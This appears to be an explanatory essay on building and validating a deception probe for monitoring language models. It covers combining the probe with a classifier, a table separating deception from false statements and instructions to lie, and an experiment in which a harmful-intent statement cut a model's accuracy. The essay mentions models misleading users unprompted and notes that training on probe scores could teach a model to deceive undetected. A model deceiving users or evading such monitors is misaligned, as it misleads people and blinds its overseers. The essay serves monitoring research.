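Fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms are real, so it would be of little use alone. Combined with the classifier, it loses nine real cases but cuts both the false alarms and the classifier's work by about 99%. This assumes that the two make independent mistakes. If a short story about a con artist fools them both, the classifier won't remove that false alarm. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes real misuse-detection systems that combine a probe with a classifier, which cost far less to run and made fewer errors.

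The team should build the best monitor it can with the probe and the best it can without it, then compare the two at the same number of false alarms and a similar cost. It should also decide who will act on an alarm. Because real cases are rare, the team will have to produce most of the test examples itself, and they shouldn't all be of the kind used in training. If the probe was trained on announced lies, for example, the team should also test it on unannounced ones. The team can do all this without knowing what the probe is detecting inside the model.

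The claim that the model represents deception does require that, and the team first has to say what deception means. Bau questions whether censorship or a hidden objective is enough to count as lying, and suggests that a deeper study would look for an intent to create a false belief. On that definition, the probe should respond when the model tries to make someone believe what it represents as false. Two simpler explanations are that the probe responds to any false statement, or to any instruction to lie:

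| What the model does | If the probe detects deception | If it detects false statements | If it detects instructions to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a developer's instruction to lie to a user | Active | Active | Active |
| Repeats a misconception it learned in training | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Receives an instruction to lie but tells the truth | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Misleads a user, unprompted, with true statements | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

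Lies told on instruction are the easiest to collect, but only the other three situations can help the team decide between these explanations. If the probe passes, the team should subtract the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model stops misleading people while its honest answers stay the same. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels would serve as controls. The team should decide beforehand how large an effect it expects.

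An experiment at Anthropic shows how another mechanism could look like deception. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would score about the same, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model was hiding answers it knew or had lost access to them. The researchers traced the errors to features for harm and refusal, which together kept certain attention heads from attending to the right answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

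A probe trained to recognise those wrong answers might really be detecting harmful requests or refusal, and researchers could easily mislabel it a deception probe. It might still be useful for monitoring similar requests, but they would have no reason to expect it to catch a model that deceives someone for another purpose. The model-focused study would therefore also show which kinds of deception the deployed monitor is likely to miss.

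Before relying on the probe in a later model, the team needs evidence that its procedure for building the probe works across models. The probe's current weights probably won't carry over, because a newly trained model may arrange its activations quite differently. The team should settle on the training data, the rule for choosing a layer and the method for setting the alarm threshold, then test this procedure on several existing models without adjusting it for each. Even if it worked on all five of five models, a success rate as low as 55% would still be plausible at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/5)), and that figure assumes the later model resembles a random draw from the models tested.

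The team will therefore have to test the new probe on the new model, with fresh examples of each situation in the table, and should repeat the comparison with other monitors. If the new model writes down less of its reasoning, a classifier that reads text may get worse, and the probe could become more valuable even if its accuracy falls slightly. The developers should also keep the probe's scores out of the new model's training. Otherwise the model may learn to deceive in ways that the probe misses, and the number of alarms would fall just as it would if the model had become more honest.
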